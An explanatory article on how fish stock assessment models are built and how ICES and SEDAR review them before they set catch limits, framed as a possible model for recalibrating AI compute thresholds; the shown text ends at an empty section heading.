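# Independent benchmark review of fish stock assessment models, and its use for recalibrating AI compute thresholds

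## What is a stock assessment model, and why is it reviewed before it sets a catch limit?

A fish stock is a group of fish of one species that managers treat as a single unit, usually because the fish live and breed in the same stretch of sea. A stock assessment is the scientific work behind its catch limit. According to NOAA Fisheries (2024), the US federal fisheries service, an assessment estimates what condition the stock is in and how much catch it can sustain. Most assessments do this with a statistical model of the population. Many agencies will not base a catch limit on a new model until a panel that includes outside scientists has examined its data, assumptions and results and judged it fit for that use. This examination is usually called a benchmark review.

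AI regulators may eventually need something similar. Some rules apply to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, called a compute threshold. As algorithms improve, developers reach the same performance with less computation, so keeping the threshold meaningful requires an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving. Like the size of a fish stock, that rate is estimated with a model rather than measured directly.

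The Magnuson-Stevens Act covers more than 500 stocks of fish and shellfish in US federal waters and requires annual catch limits based on the "best scientific information available". According to NOAA's *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025), government scientists complete about 200 assessments a year, choosing stocks by their value, the available data and the time since the last assessment. Most stocks are therefore not assessed in a given year.

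### The data and the model

*Stock Assessment 101*, a training course by the US government fisheries scientist Clay Porch (2023), opens by quoting the British fisheries scientist John Shepherd: "Fish are just like trees, except they are invisible and they keep moving around". Since nobody can count the stock, analysts work from three kinds of indirect evidence.

Catch data cover everything that fishing removes, including fish that crews throw back dead. They come from landing records, logbooks, observers on board and, for anglers, telephone and mail surveys. Abundance data come mostly from research surveys, in which a vessel fishes with standard gear at stations chosen by a statistical design. Such a survey normally gives a relative index. If the average haul halves, the stock has probably halved, but the haul alone does not show how many fish there are. Where no survey exists, analysts may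 use the catch rates of fishing boats, which carry more risk of bias because skippers go where the fish are. Biological data describe growth, age at maturity, movement and natural death.

An age-structured model, the standard type for major fisheries, keeps a separate tally for the fish born in each year (a year class) and follows them as they age. If N(a, y) is the number of fish of age a at the start of year y, then

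N(a+1, y+1) = N(a, y) · exp(−(F + M))

Here F is fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing removes fish, and M is natural mortality, the rate at which they die of everything else. Both act continuously through the year, so they are added inside the exponential. With M = 0.2 and no fishing, exp(−0.2), or 82%, of the year class survives the year. With fishing at F = 0.3 as well, survival drops to exp(−0.5), or 61%. In a full model, F varies with age because small fish slip through the nets, and the analyst has to choose a curve, called selectivity, to describe that variation. The model also has to estimate the size of the new year class that joins at the youngest age each year.

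Software then fits the model to data from a real stock. It starts with trial values for the unknowns, computes the catches, survey index and age samples that such a stock would have produced, and adjusts the values until these match the real data as closely as possible. The fitted model gives F and the number of fish at each age for every year. The spawning stock biomass, which is the total weight of mature fish, is calculated by multiplying the number at each age by the average weight and the share that are mature, then adding up the results for all ages.

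### From biomass to a catch limit

A biomass estimate of 50,000 tonnes is hard to interpret without reference points to compare it with. NOAA Fisheries' *Stock SMART Data Dictionary* (2020) bases its definitions on the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest long-term average catch that a stock can give. FMSY is the fishing mortality (F) that would produce that yield on average, and BMSY is the corresponding stock size. Assessments also recommend limits for biomass and fishing mortality. A stock is "overfished" if its biomass is below the limit, and it is undergoing "overfishing" if F is above the limit. A stock that fleets ran down twenty years ago may still be overfished even if fishing today is light.

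A harvest control rule turns these estimates into a catch limit. A common form holds F at a target while biomass is above a trigger level and reduces F in proportion once biomass falls below it. Managers agree on the rule beforehand, so they have less to negotiate when a new estimate arrives, but any error in the estimate passes more or less directly into the catch limit.

US managers use two quantities to set an annual catch limit. The overfishing limit (OFL) is the catch that would result from fishing the estimated stock at the fishing mortality limit. A council's scientific committee then recommends an acceptable biological catch (ABC), which is normally lower to allow for scientific uncertainty, and the annual catch limit may not exceed the ABC. On the US West Coast, the size of that allowance depends on a number called sigma, which grows with the years since the last assessment and so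 reduces the catch the fleet is allowed. Running recent catches through an old model does not reset sigma under the draft of the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process for 2027-2028* (2026).

An invented example shows how much can depend on the assumed value of M. A stock consists of a single year class of fish weighing 1 kg each. A survey catches 80 fish per haul at the start of one year and 40 at the start of the next, so half the fish have died and F + M = ln 2 = 0.69. The fleet caught 10 million fish that year. The survey does not show what share of the deaths fishing caused, because that share is F/(F + M) and depends on M. If fishing caused 71% of the deaths, 14.1 million fish died, and since that was half the stock, 14.1 million remain. If fishing caused only 42%, 23.6 million died and 23.6 million remain. The control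 rule in this example sets F at 0.2 when biomass is at least 20,000 tonnes and reduces it in proportion below that.

| Invented example | M = 0.2 | M = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| F + M, from the survey | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| F last year | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Fishing's share of deaths | 71% | 42% |
| Biomass now | 14,100 t | 23,600 t |
| F under the control rule | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Catch limit for next year | 1,700 t | 3,600 t |

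Both versions reproduce the catch and the survey exactly, so the fit does not show which is right. The biomass estimates differ by two thirds, but the catch limits differ by a factor of more than two because the smaller stock also falls below the trigger. If M is 0.2 and managers adopt the higher limit, the fleet will fish at an F of about 0.33 instead of the 0.14 that the rule would set. A real assessment would have this problem to a lesser degree, because its many year classes and age samples carry some information about M and it would recalculate the reference points for each value of M.

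### Why competent analysts disagree

Analysts can easily disagree about natural mortality (M). In *Those who fail to learn from history are condemned to repeat it*, a review of good practice in stock assessment, Punt (2023) calls M the least well known of the key parameters, because direct data on natural deaths are very rare. Analysts often infer M from the maximum age of the species or from other traits, and Punt cites work that found errors of 50 to 200% in such indirect estimates. The doubling of M in the example is well inside that range. Models in Punt's simulations estimated M quite precisely, but the fitted models had the right structure. He warns that the estimate can be badly off when the structure is wrong.

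Selectivity causes a subtler difficulty. If the catch contains few old fish, they may have died, or they may be alive in deeper water where the nets do not reach them. An analyst who assumes that some fleet or survey catches the oldest fish as readily as the middle-aged ones will conclude that the missing fish have died, and will estimate higher mortality and a more depleted stock. If the analyst instead lets selectivity decline with age for every fleet and survey, the model may include a "cryptic biomass" of old fish that are never caught. Declining selectivity and natural mortality have much the same effect on the data, so the model's fit does little to distinguish them. Analysts also cannot simply rely on a statistical criterion to decide. Punt reports a simulation study of three species in which the Akaike information criterion, a common score for comparing models, was not a reliable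 way to choose among selectivity curves.

Punt lists about twenty such questions, including where the stock's boundaries lie, what year the model should start in, whether growth changes over time and how much weight to give each data source. Modern software packages offer many options for each. He concludes that different analysts may build quite different assessments from the same data, and he supports this with comparisons of successive assessments of the same stock. Estimated biomass changes from one assessment to the next partly because of new data, and partly because of choices made by the analysts and by the groups that reviewed the drafts.

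The models aren't arbitrary, since some choices fit the data badly or contradict known biology, and reviewers can detect these with diagnostics (calculations and plots that test the fit and the predictions). But several defensible models usually remain, and they can imply different catch limits. The analyst's choice among them affects fishermen's incomes and the state of the stock, so there is a good case for having other experts review it before it takes effect.

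### Benchmark, operational and update assessments

It would be impractical for agencies to reopen every choice every year, so they concentrate that work in a benchmark assessment, which builds the first model for a stock or re-examines the data, structure and assumptions of an existing one. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fisheries in the North Atlantic, uses benchmarks to agree on a method for later assessments to follow, with a new benchmark every three to five years (ICES, 2019). It records the method in a document called the stock annex.

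An update assessment adds new years of data to the approved model and changes as little else as possible. The Pacific Fishery Management Council bars substantial changes to the data sources, the software, the population model's structure, the statistical fitting method and the method for deriving reference points. Analysts may correct errors, and may drop a data source that has come to conflict with the other data if they document the reasons. The council advises against an update when the last assessment is at least ten years old. It sends benchmark assessments to a special review panel, and updates only to a subcommittee of its scientific committee.

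SEDAR (Southeast Data, Assessment and Review), the assessment process for the southeastern United States, used to have a type between these two called a standard assessment, which brought in new data and left some leeway to change the model. SEDAR (2015) put the time needed at around nine months for a benchmark, four to six for a standard assessment and around three for an update, with independent outside experts only at the benchmark. SEDAR's history of the change records that in 2018 the regional science centre asked to replace "standard" and "update" with "operational" for assessments from 2020 on. SEDAR's *Research Track, Benchmark, and Operational Assessment Process Guidance Document* (2023) confirms that operational assessments were to absorb both older types. The Gulf Council (2024), which manages federal fisheries in the Gulf of Mexico, tells its members that everything is open to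 reconsideration in a benchmark, while an operational assessment puts new data through the accepted model with limited changes. Usage varies even within one agency, since the national data dictionary of NOAA Fisheries counts benchmarks as a kind of operational assessment.

A benchmark decision stays in use for years. SEDAR's first project produced a model for red porgy, a reef fish of the South Atlantic coast, which analysts updated in 2006 and again in 2012. If a panel accepts a poor value for the natural mortality rate (M), each update is likely to repeat it. This is the practical reason to spend outside reviewers' scarce time on the benchmark.

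### Review for a decision and review for a journal

*Overview of New Zealand's Fisheries Science Peer Review Processes* (Ministry of Fisheries, 2010) explains why a model published in a journal still needs a separate review. Journal review takes many months and sometimes years. Journals often welcome exploratory or contentious work, since later papers can dispute it, and they generally don't ask referees to consider what would happen if somebody acted on the results. A fisheries panel has to consider those consequences, because a novel model with a weakness may deserve publication but still be a bad basis for setting next year's catch limit.

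The ministry was especially concerned about bias, the tendency of an estimate to err in one direction. If an uncertain estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, managers can allow for the uncertainty by allowing less fishing. When an estimate is biased, they have no warning that they need to adjust, and the ministry thought this could lead to disastrous decisions.

New Zealand's working groups also start their review earlier than a journal referee, who sees a finished manuscript when it is too late to change the survey design. They review the design of the data collection, then the analysis while it is under way, and finally whether the conclusions follow. After hearing the technical experts, the chair of a working group decides whether an analysis is acceptable, what additional analyses the group needs, and which model becomes the base case, the version on which the advice will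 mainly rest. If the reviewers doubt the value of M, they can ask the analysts to rerun the model with another value and see how the biomass estimate changes.

Assessment and review are done to a deadline, because the fishing year for most New Zealand stocks begins on 1 October. Catch data become usable only in the preceding December or January, and most assessment groups start meeting in February or March. Their conclusions go into a summary report for managers, who often use the results weeks or months before the full technical reports get their final review. The ministry calculated that slower review would leave decisions based on information a year to 18 months out of date, and considered any delay of more than a few weeks unworkable for most assessments. It was defending its own system, and its argument is strongest for stocks that fluctuate quickly. For long-lived, slow-growing species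 such as orange roughy, where disputes were also fiercest, the ministry itself sometimes brought in panels of overseas experts.

*Patterns and practices in fisheries assessment peer review systems* (2020) compared national, multilateral and private systems and identified no single best design. It found a recurring trade-off between thoroughness and timeliness, along with limited money and a small pool of qualified reviewers. Unlike a journal editor, who can reject a paper and publish another, fisheries managers need a catch limit for the coming season even if the panel rejects the model, so they also need a fall-back method for setting one.

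## How does ICES run a benchmark?

ICES is an intergovernmental marine science organisation based in Copenhagen, with member countries on both sides of the North Atlantic. The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and other authorities ask it how much their fleets should catch, then negotiate the limits themselves. According to ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities (2023)* (2024), the advice aims at the maximum sustainable yield while applying the precautionary approach, the principle that managers should take more care when information is poor.

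Scientists from national fisheries institutes do the yearly assessments in standing expert groups, each responsible for a set of stocks. ICES's *Working Group on the Assessment of Demersal Stocks in the North Sea* describes one such group, which covers cod, haddock, plaice and other fish that live near the seabed. The group's members check the new data, update and audit each assessment, write a first draft of the advice and plan future benchmarks. The Advisory Committee, on which each member country has a seat, is responsible for the final advice.

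In 2008 this committee agreed to move the choice of methods out of the expert groups' yearly sessions and into separate workshops. ICES's *Report of the Benchmark Workshop Planning Group* (2008) describes a benchmark as an intense effort to find the most defensible method for a stock. Such an effort is hard to fit into a yearly meeting, where the scientists have many stocks to update before a deadline. The planning group also wanted experts from outside ICES to take part, for their ideas and for the credibility they would add. It set the interval of three to five years because conditions change and nobody should update the same assessment indefinitely. Benchmark workshops began in 2009, according to ICES's news article *‘X’ marks the stock*.

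### From the issue list to an approved proposal

A full benchmark generally takes more than a year from proposal to approval, and it starts in the expert group. For each stock, the group keeps an issue list of problems to solve before the next benchmark. The template in ICES's *Report of the Working Group on Data Needs for Assessments and Advice* (2018) has rows for natural mortality, discards, surveys and other parts of the assessment. For each problem, the group enters the work and data needed and the person responsible. It also enters the outside expertise the workshop will need, with proposed names, so the scientists whose model will be examined can influence who examines it.

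The Benchmark Oversight Group, which guides the process on behalf of the Advisory Committee, then ranks the proposals. Its criteria under ICES's *Guidelines for Benchmarks* (2023) include how well prepared a benchmark is, the perceived risks and the time since the last benchmark. These criteria can conflict. A stock with a failing assessment may rank high on risk, but the workshop will have little to review if nobody has prepared the new data. The Oversight Group recommends which benchmarks to run, and the Advisory Committee decides.

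Governments can also request a benchmark. The European Commission told the North Western Waters Advisory Council, which represents fishing and other interests, that a benchmark needs a reason, such as new data, a better model or doubts about the existing method (The Fishing Daily, *EU Reaffirms ICES Authority on Stock Benchmarking Amid NWWAC Concerns*). For stocks that the EU manages jointly with the United Kingdom, both have to agree on the request.

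Preparation has been a weak point. A subgroup set up in December 2015 by the Advisory Committee and its benchmark steering group found that ICES too often changed benchmark decisions soon after making them, held too many meetings and gave experts too little time to prepare. The subgroup proposed a scoping workshop every three or four years, where scientists, managers and stakeholders would agree on the main problems, who would work on them and what resources they needed. ICES would hold the benchmark only when the work was ready. Scientists who heard the proposal at an open session in 2016 thought it too complex, and the Advisory Committee decided to begin with test cases on North Sea and herring stocks. ICES has since made some use of scoping. The current benchmark of Baltic salmon, for example, began with a scoping stage in November 2025.

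### The data workshop

At the first large meeting of a full benchmark, participants decide which data the model should use. ICES's guidelines for this stage begin with the boundaries of the stock. A group that wants to redraw them must first show that the evidence, for example from genetics or tagging, is robust, and that it can rebuild the catch and survey series for the new area in time. If it cannot, it must consult the benchmark steering group on whether to keep the old boundaries or postpone the benchmark.

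ICES scientists generally estimate natural mortality using a multispecies model of how many fish are eaten by predators or a formula based on the species' traits, or they simply assume a value such as 0.2. When they use a formula, they should propose a baseline and alternatives so that the modellers can test how much the results depend on the choice.

The team also has to explain every adjustment to the official landings. If it suspects that the historical catch reports are wrong, it should consult stakeholders and then supply several plausible catch histories. Discards are a particular problem in EU waters. Rules phased in from 2015 require crews to land fish of certain species that they would once have thrown back, so discard estimates from before and after the change may not be comparable.

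Age data can go wrong in the laboratory as well as at sea. Technicians estimate age from growth rings in the ear bones or scales, and laboratories may read the rings differently or change how they read them over the years. A useful check is whether a large year class stays large in the samples as it gets older. The team also looks for gaps that analysts have filled with age samples from another country's fleet, sometimes without considering their quality.

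At the end, the team draws up a table of recommended inputs with measures of their quality, and lists the data it rejected. The team should finish within two weeks so that the modellers have time to question the recommendations or run their own analyses. The assessment workshop must later explain any recommended data that it changed or left out.

A data workshop can change an assessment considerably before anyone chooses a model. In ICES's *Benchmark Workshop on Selected North Sea and Celtic Sea Stocks (WKBNSCS)*, scientists revised the figures for landings, discards, biomass indices, fish weights, maturity and natural mortality for all three stocks they examined: plaice in the eastern English Channel, turbot in the North Sea and whiting in the Irish Sea.

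Fishing organisations and other stakeholders may attend a benchmark and bring data. According to ICES's *Benchmark Invitation* (2022), they should first contact the ICES chair, who can tell them whether a data series is relevant, based for example on its length. Before the latest mackerel benchmark, the Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC), a stakeholder body for fisheries on open-water species, wanted an annual survey of fishers as a cross-check on ICES advice (PelAC, 2024).

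### The assessment workshop

The assessment workshop usually lasts five days and brings together the stock's analysts, other scientists, stakeholders and external reviewers. One chair comes from ICES and another from the external reviewers. ICES recruits these reviewers from outside the ICES community to comment on the methods and settings. ICES's *Benchmarks* page describes external review as continuing throughout the process. This gives reviewers a chance to change the model before it is final, but they also share in the group's decisions.

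In a full benchmark, the group must evaluate whether the chosen method suits the stock. The 2023 guidelines have a separate annex for category 1 stocks, which have enough data for a full assessment and forecast. Stocks with less data fall into other categories, with simpler assessment methods.

ICES's *Benchmark workshop for selected plaice stocks (WKBPLAICE)* illustrates the decisions involved. For one plaice stock, the scientists combined two trawl surveys into a single index of abundance. They also had to decide what share of the plaice thrown back by crews survives, so they ran the assessment with low, medium and high survival. The choice affected estimated spawning stock biomass more than fishing mortality. After discussion, the group adopted the medium assumption. It also compared versions of natural mortality that varied with age and over time, and several configurations of SAM, a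 statistical model that tracks the stock by age. The participants then agreed on the final assessment, the reference points and the method for the short-term forecast.

Reference points belong in the same review because a new model can change the apparent history of the stock. At ICES's *Benchmark workshop on mackerel and Norwegian spring-spawning herring (WKBMACNSSH)*, participants revised the herring's reference points. They based the biomass limit on estimates of spawning stock and young fish from 1988 onwards. They still regarded advice based on the existing management plan as precautionary, but strongly encouraged a new simulation test because the earlier calculations assumed that fleets would not exceed the advised catch.

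A benchmark aims for consensus, which in ICES does not necessarily mean that everyone agrees. When the Advisory Committee discussed its own decisions in September 2022, it distinguished consensus from unanimity. Consensus means that most members want to go ahead, and those who object accept the decision even though they still disagree. The minutes (ICES, 2023) concern the committee and not the workshops, but the distinction is useful for reading a report that says a group "agreed", because some members may have been much less convinced than others.

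The group can also agree on a model without solving every problem. The plaice workshop did not get through its whole issue list, but the group in effect judged its model good enough to use for now. The remaining items went into the reviewers' report and back onto the list as recommendations for further work.

### Approval, the stock annex and who can overrule

The Benchmark Oversight Group and the Advisory Committee review the result before it enters the yearly advice, so ICES wants a full benchmark finished and documented well before the expert group's next meeting. The key document is the stock annex, which records the data, model settings, forecast method and reference points that the group should use. At that meeting, the group applies the annex to the latest data and drafts the advice.

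A new method may also require changes to the advice document. During the revision of the salmon assessment, ICES planned to send a draft advice sheet to the North Atlantic Salmon Conservation Organization (NASCO) and revise it in response to comments (NASCO, *Update on the Streamlining of the ICES Advice*, 2023). NASCO could say whether the new format suited its needs, but the Advisory Committee had to approve the sheet's format and content.

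The Advisory Committee, not the external reviewers, bears final responsibility for every benchmark and approves the outcome. An advice drafting group can also make changes later, when it works on the expert group's draft before the committee approves it. According to PelAC (2026), one such group replaced the recruitment assumption in the mackerel forecast, against the recommendations of both the expert group and the benchmark, which cut the advised catch from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes. PelAC did not dispute the final figure, but it thought the process lacked transparency.

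Expert groups also have some freedom. At the Advisory Committee's 2022 meeting, the head of ICES's advice department encouraged members to tell their colleagues that they could depart from a stock annex if they documented the changes. Members disagreed about how much power the expert groups should have, so the committee's leaders promised clearer guidance on how far such departures could go.

### Smaller changes and the inter-benchmark

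Not every change justifies a full benchmark. The 2023 guidelines provide for three levels of review.

| Level | What it may change | Who reviews it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group | Small, mainly technical parts of the method | The expert group | Part of the group's own work |
| Review | One or two larger matters, such as a whole data series, the age range or natural mortality | A review group from outside the expert group | Generally one year |
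| Full benchmark | All data, methods and underlying assumptions | External experts, then the Oversight Group and Advisory Committee | Generally more than one year |

Reviewers at the middle level must come from outside the expert group, but this condition alone does not exclude scientists from elsewhere in ICES. That could matter for changes to natural mortality (M), which can go through at this level without a full benchmark. In the invented example in the previous section, doubling M more than doubled the catch limit.

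In 2022 the committee's chair recalled that an initial ICES document had included the potential impact on the advice among the considerations for choosing a procedure. The Benchmark Oversight Group preferred to look only at how much of the method would change, because it saw the quality of the assessment as the main concern. This has the advantage that scientists can choose the level of review before they know whether the new catch advice will be higher or lower, but a minor technical change with a large effect on catches may get only a light review.

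Before 2023 ICES also used the inter-benchmark protocol, a procedure for repairing a model between full benchmarks. The usual trigger was a retrospective pattern, in which each new year of data shifts the earlier estimates in the same direction. Scientists often discovered the problem during the assessment season, when they had no time to organise a full benchmark. An inter-benchmark could provide a short-term repair until a full benchmark took place.

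ICES's *Interbenchmark protocol on Faroese demersal stocks (IBPFAR 2022)* shows how this worked for three stocks around the Faroe Islands. One change reduced the retrospective patterns but didn't remove them. The scientists then corrected other faults, which reduced the patterns further, and recalculated the reference points. They recommended the repaired models but also prepared a simpler method for each stock, for use in the advice if new data in 2022 again pushed the retrospective patterns outside ICES's limits.

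The committee's minutes from September 2022 refer to an "escalating number" of inter-benchmarks, and one of them made as much work for the ICES secretariat as a full benchmark. Some members still wanted to keep a flexible route for problems that appeared during the season. The committee asked the Oversight Group for new guidelines, and the three levels replaced the older division between reviews, inter-benchmarks and full benchmarks.

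Expert groups can now make small changes themselves, which should save work, but larger changes may take longer than before. If a group finds in spring that it needs a different assumption about natural mortality, the change has to be made at the review level. That process generally takes a year, so it will probably miss that season's advice. Until it is finished, the group has to continue with the old method, make a documented departure from the stock annex, or use a simpler method.

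### The schedule and the interval in practice

ICES's schedule for 2026 to 2028 lists fourteen processes. Eleven are full benchmarks covering 36 fish or shellfish stocks, with reports due on eleven stocks in 2026, twelve in 2027 and thirteen in 2028. Two others deal with bycatch and vulnerable seabed ecosystems. The last is a review-level benchmark of Northern Shelf cod, scheduled from September 2025 to August 2026. The plans for 2028 are provisional, and most of that year's workshops have no exact date.

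Blue whiting shares a full benchmark with a pollack stock and the sole of the eastern English Channel. The data workshop is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 and the assessment workshop for 22–26 February 2027, a gap of a little over ten weeks that includes the Christmas holidays. If the data team takes the two weeks allowed for its report, the modellers will have about eight weeks with the final recommendations. Baltic salmon has a slower timetable. After scoping in November 2025, its data meeting was set for May 2026 and its final workshop for 30 November–4 December, more than six months later.

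ICES sometimes groups stocks by assessment model instead of by region. Two of the workshops in the schedule cover twelve stocks with SPiCT, a relatively simple model that tracks total biomass without separating the fish by age. *Benchmark workshop on application of Stock Synthesis (SS3) on selected stocks (WKBSS3)* (Aristegui-Ezquibela, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first ICES benchmark devoted entirely to stocks assessed with Stock Synthesis, a widely used modelling package, with four stocks on its agenda. Reviewers who know the software well can help with every stock in such a workshop, although they may know less about the local fisheries.

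At an average of twelve stocks a year, ICES could fully benchmark 36 to 60 stocks every three to five years. The news article on benchmarking applies that interval only to the main stocks, and even some of these have waited longer. ICES's *Report of the Benchmark Workshop on Widely Distributed Stocks (WKWIDE)* (2017) covers mackerel and two horse mackerel stocks, all of which support large international fisheries. *Benchmark workshop on horse mackerel and boarfish (WKBHMB)* (Bleijenberg, Brazier and colleagues, 2024) covers the horse mackerel stocks again, and PelAC's recommendation gives March 2025 as the date of the next mackerel benchmark.

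| Stock | Earlier review | Next full benchmark | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast Atlantic mackerel | Full benchmark, January–February 2017 | March 2025 | About 8 years |
| Western horse mackerel | Full benchmark, January–February 2017 | 2024 | About 7 years |
| North Sea horse mackerel | Full benchmark, January–February 2017 | 2024 | About 7 years |
| Sole, eastern English Channel | Inter-benchmark, summer 2022 | February 2027 (planned) | About 4½ years |

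The sole falls within the intended range only because the count starts from an inter-benchmark. Four stocks are too few to give an average for ICES as a whole, and smaller revisions may have changed a model between the dates in the table. Outside reviewers of the stock assessments at Norway's Institute of Marine Research (IMR) noted that the frequency of ICES benchmarks varies.

A long interval between benchmarks is not necessarily a sign of neglect. If the data are consistent and the model still predicts well, reopening it after four years may take reviewers' time that another stock needs more. The European Commission's position is that a benchmark requires new data, a better model or a specific concern, so such a model could be left alone. This approach relies on somebody noticing when a model has become unreliable, and between benchmarks that task falls mainly to the expert group that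 runs the model.

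## How do SEDAR and the other US regional panels review an assessment?

Part of the US review procedure is set by law, whereas ICES writes its own in guidelines that its committees can revise. The Magnuson-Stevens Act created eight regional fishery management councils, whose members include state fisheries officials, a regional administrator from NOAA Fisheries and people with experience of commercial or recreational fishing. Each council proposes rules for its fisheries, and NOAA Fisheries approves and implements them. The act sets ten national standards for these rules, and National Standard 2 requires them to be based on the best scientific information available.

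Each council must have a Scientific and Statistical Committee (SSC) of federal, state, academic or independent scientists. In 2006, Congress amended the act to make the SSC's recommendation, in practice the acceptable biological catch (ABC), a ceiling on the annual catch limit. A council may set a lower limit or ask the SSC to reconsider, but it cannot set a higher one. Some council members earn their living from the fishery, so there is an obvious case for having scientists set this ceiling.

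The act also allows the government and a council to establish a formal peer review process for the science. NOAA's guidelines for National Standard 2 set requirements for reviewers' expertise and independence. SEDAR has counted as an acceptable process under these rules since 2016, according to SEDAR (2026). This status is useful because fishing businesses and conservation groups can challenge a catch limit in court, where the agency has to defend the science behind it.

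### SEDAR's purpose and oversight

The Southeast Fisheries Science Center (SEFSC), the NOAA laboratory that produces most of the region's assessments, started SEDAR with the South Atlantic council in 2002. They wanted more reliable assessments and a robust, independent review of each one. The Gulf and Caribbean councils joined in 2003. According to training slides from the Gulf Council, SEDAR was also meant to broaden participation and improve planning, but was never meant to handle every assessment the region needs.

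Nine organisations, called cooperators, now oversee the programme. They include the three councils, several parts of NOAA Fisheries, two interstate commissions and Florida's wildlife agency. Their representatives sit on a steering committee that approves the policies and the schedule. The councils hold six of its twelve seats, but the chair is the director of the science centre, the agency whose models are usually under review.

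SEDAR's current rules, the *Standard Operating Policies and Procedures* (2026), which the committee approved on 12 February 2026, list optional components for the data, assessment and review stages. The cooperator responsible for the stock and the agency doing the assessment negotiate which components each project will use. A project with a data workshop, an assessment panel and outside reviewers comes closest to a full benchmark, while a lighter project may leave out all three.

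### Who sets the questions and who takes part

The cooperator works with the assessment agency to draft the terms of reference, which are the written questions that each panel must answer. The cooperator may ask its own scientists and advisers to comment before it approves them. The agency therefore helps write the questions that reviewers will use to judge its work. This is practical because the analysts know where the model is weak, but they may fail to ask about a problem they have overlooked.

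The cooperator also appoints the panellists. A council must choose them from a standing pool of advisers, which can include scientists, fishermen and members of environmental groups. The science centre and NOAA's regional office decide which of their own employees take part. Council members who attend as official representatives may observe but not serve as panellists, which keeps the people who will vote on the catch limit out of the scientific decisions.

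Panels in the data and assessment stages decide by consensus, not by vote. SEDAR defines consensus as a position that all participants can "live with", even if some would have preferred another. A panel can also recommend several values for one parameter. In the invented example from the first section, it could recommend both values of natural mortality (M), even though they lead to very different catch limits. If the panel cannot reach consensus, its report must describe the competing views. All its recommendations are advisory. The assessment agency decides what goes into the model and must explain its choice in the final report where the panel could not agree.

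The Gulf Council uses an imaginary dispute between two scientists to teach new participants about consensus. One scientist wants to exclude a survey because its samples are small and its signal is noisy. The other wants to keep it because there is little other data on abundance. The panel resolves the dispute by combining the survey with a similar one, which gives a larger sample and keeps the information. This compromise is reasonable if both surveys measure the same population, which the panel should check before adopting it.

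Panels may not consider how a choice will affect regulations or catches. If a participant keeps raising the subject after a warning, the chair can ask them to leave, and can refuse to call on them if they stay. The rule is meant to stop people from choosing a mortality rate because of the quota it would produce. An experienced participant can still work out privately which choice would favour higher catches, but has to defend that choice on scientific grounds.

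### The data and assessment stages

SEDAR starts with a call or webinar to identify the available data. If the stock's boundaries are in doubt, a separate panel considers them first. The cooperator and agency then decide how much to discuss the data. At a data workshop, the largest option, panellists examine all the catch records, surveys and biological information. Small groups work on each type of data, and the whole panel makes decisions in open session. A series of webinars covers only some of the data.

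A topical working group deals only with questions named in the terms of reference. It normally holds one webinar to request analyses and another to discuss the results and make recommendations. The South Atlantic council's plans for Spanish mackerel, for example, include one such group on natural mortality and another on catches in the north of the stock's range. A topical group can give a difficult parameter more attention than a general meeting would, but it has no mandate to examine a survey missing from the terms of reference, even if that survey is the source of the problem.

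In the traditional assessment stage, a panel of scientists, including the analysts, meets in public webinars to discuss the model's structure and uncertainty and identify a preferred version. Fishermen may attend as appointed observers and answer questions about fishing practices. The analysts then write a report on the data, the model and its diagnostics, and submit it for review.

SEDAR announces its meetings in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and records the full sessions. Anyone may attend, comment at set times or submit written comments. The public can read the working papers and final reports, including the names and affiliations of everyone who attended. Draft reports go only to panellists, cooperator staff and appointed observers. SEDAR does not archive the data sets, and its panels may not see confidential fishing records. Topical working groups may also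 discuss matters by telephone or email, as long as they go over the final decisions in a public session.

### The rules of the review stage

A review workshop typically has three reviewers from the Center for Independent Experts (CIE), a NOAA programme that supplies outside scientists through a contractor. The cooperator may appoint two more. If several cooperators share the stock, each may appoint one reviewer, and all should have the same number on the panel.

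The cooperator also appoints the chair. If the cooperator is a council, the chair is preferably a member of its SSC. The chair runs the meeting but does not act as a reviewer, and compiles the panel's report and submits it once the reviewers have approved it. Normally nobody else helps write the report. Scientists who worked on the assessment present it and answer questions. The panel can also question the appointed observers, who do not join the deliberations.

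The panel must judge whether the assessment is scientifically sound and whether it gives decision makers an adequate picture of the uncertainty. It may not give specific management advice or conduct an alternative assessment. It may request minor corrections and additional sensitivity runs, in which the analysts rerun the model with a changed assumption. The analysts record the results in an addendum.

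If staff cannot correct a serious deficiency before the workshop ends, or if the panel's requested changes would amount to a new assessment, the panel must state in writing what remedies the assessment requires. It must also suggest how to make the corrections and review the result. Under the procedures, the panel judges when a series of requested runs has become an alternative assessment. A panel that reads the rule strictly may stop at a written list of remedies, while another would keep testing versions of the model with the analysts.

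How much of this is possible depends on whether the review is a workshop or a written review. In a decision tree from May, SEDAR (2026) bases that choice on how much interaction the parties expect between reviewers and analysts.

| | Review workshop | Hybrid desk review | Desk review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the analysts | Throughout the meeting | One webinar, then none | None |
| CIE reviewers | Three | Three, if possible | Three, if possible |
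| Reviewers the cooperator may add | Usually up to two | One | One |
| Result | A joint panel report | Individual reviews | Individual reviews |

SEDAR generally prefers a workshop, but it allows a desk review if a project is late, the assessment suits that format or there is no money for a meeting. A reviewer working alone cannot ask for a new model run to see how the biomass estimate changes. Three separate reviews may also reach different conclusions, and the cooperator's scientists then have to decide how to handle the differences.

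The cooperator's own technical committee reviews many assessments without outside reviewers. According to SEDAR, the CIE is meant for high-priority cases, such as a stock's first assessment, a new type of model, conflicting data or a controversial result. NOAA's science and technology office coordinates requests for CIE reviews nationwide.

All reviewers must be independent of the assessment and, since the 2026 revision, of the data. The steering committee discussed this rule in July 2026 because a cooperator had appointed a reviewer who had also been on the assessment panel. The cooperator had not found anyone else willing to serve. NOAA's lawyers warned that such an appointment could give a court grounds to overturn the agency's decision, especially for a controversial stock. A panel of only CIE reviewers would have avoided the problem, but some cooperators were uncomfortable with that.

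The committee accepted that people who took an active part in the earlier stages should not be reviewers. It also confirmed that cooperators make the final decision on appointments. SEDAR staff will point out conflicts but will honour the cooperator's choice, so the rule depends largely on the cooperator's willingness to follow it. The committee planned to consider at its next meeting whether people who took part only in the data stage could still be eligible.

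### The second gate

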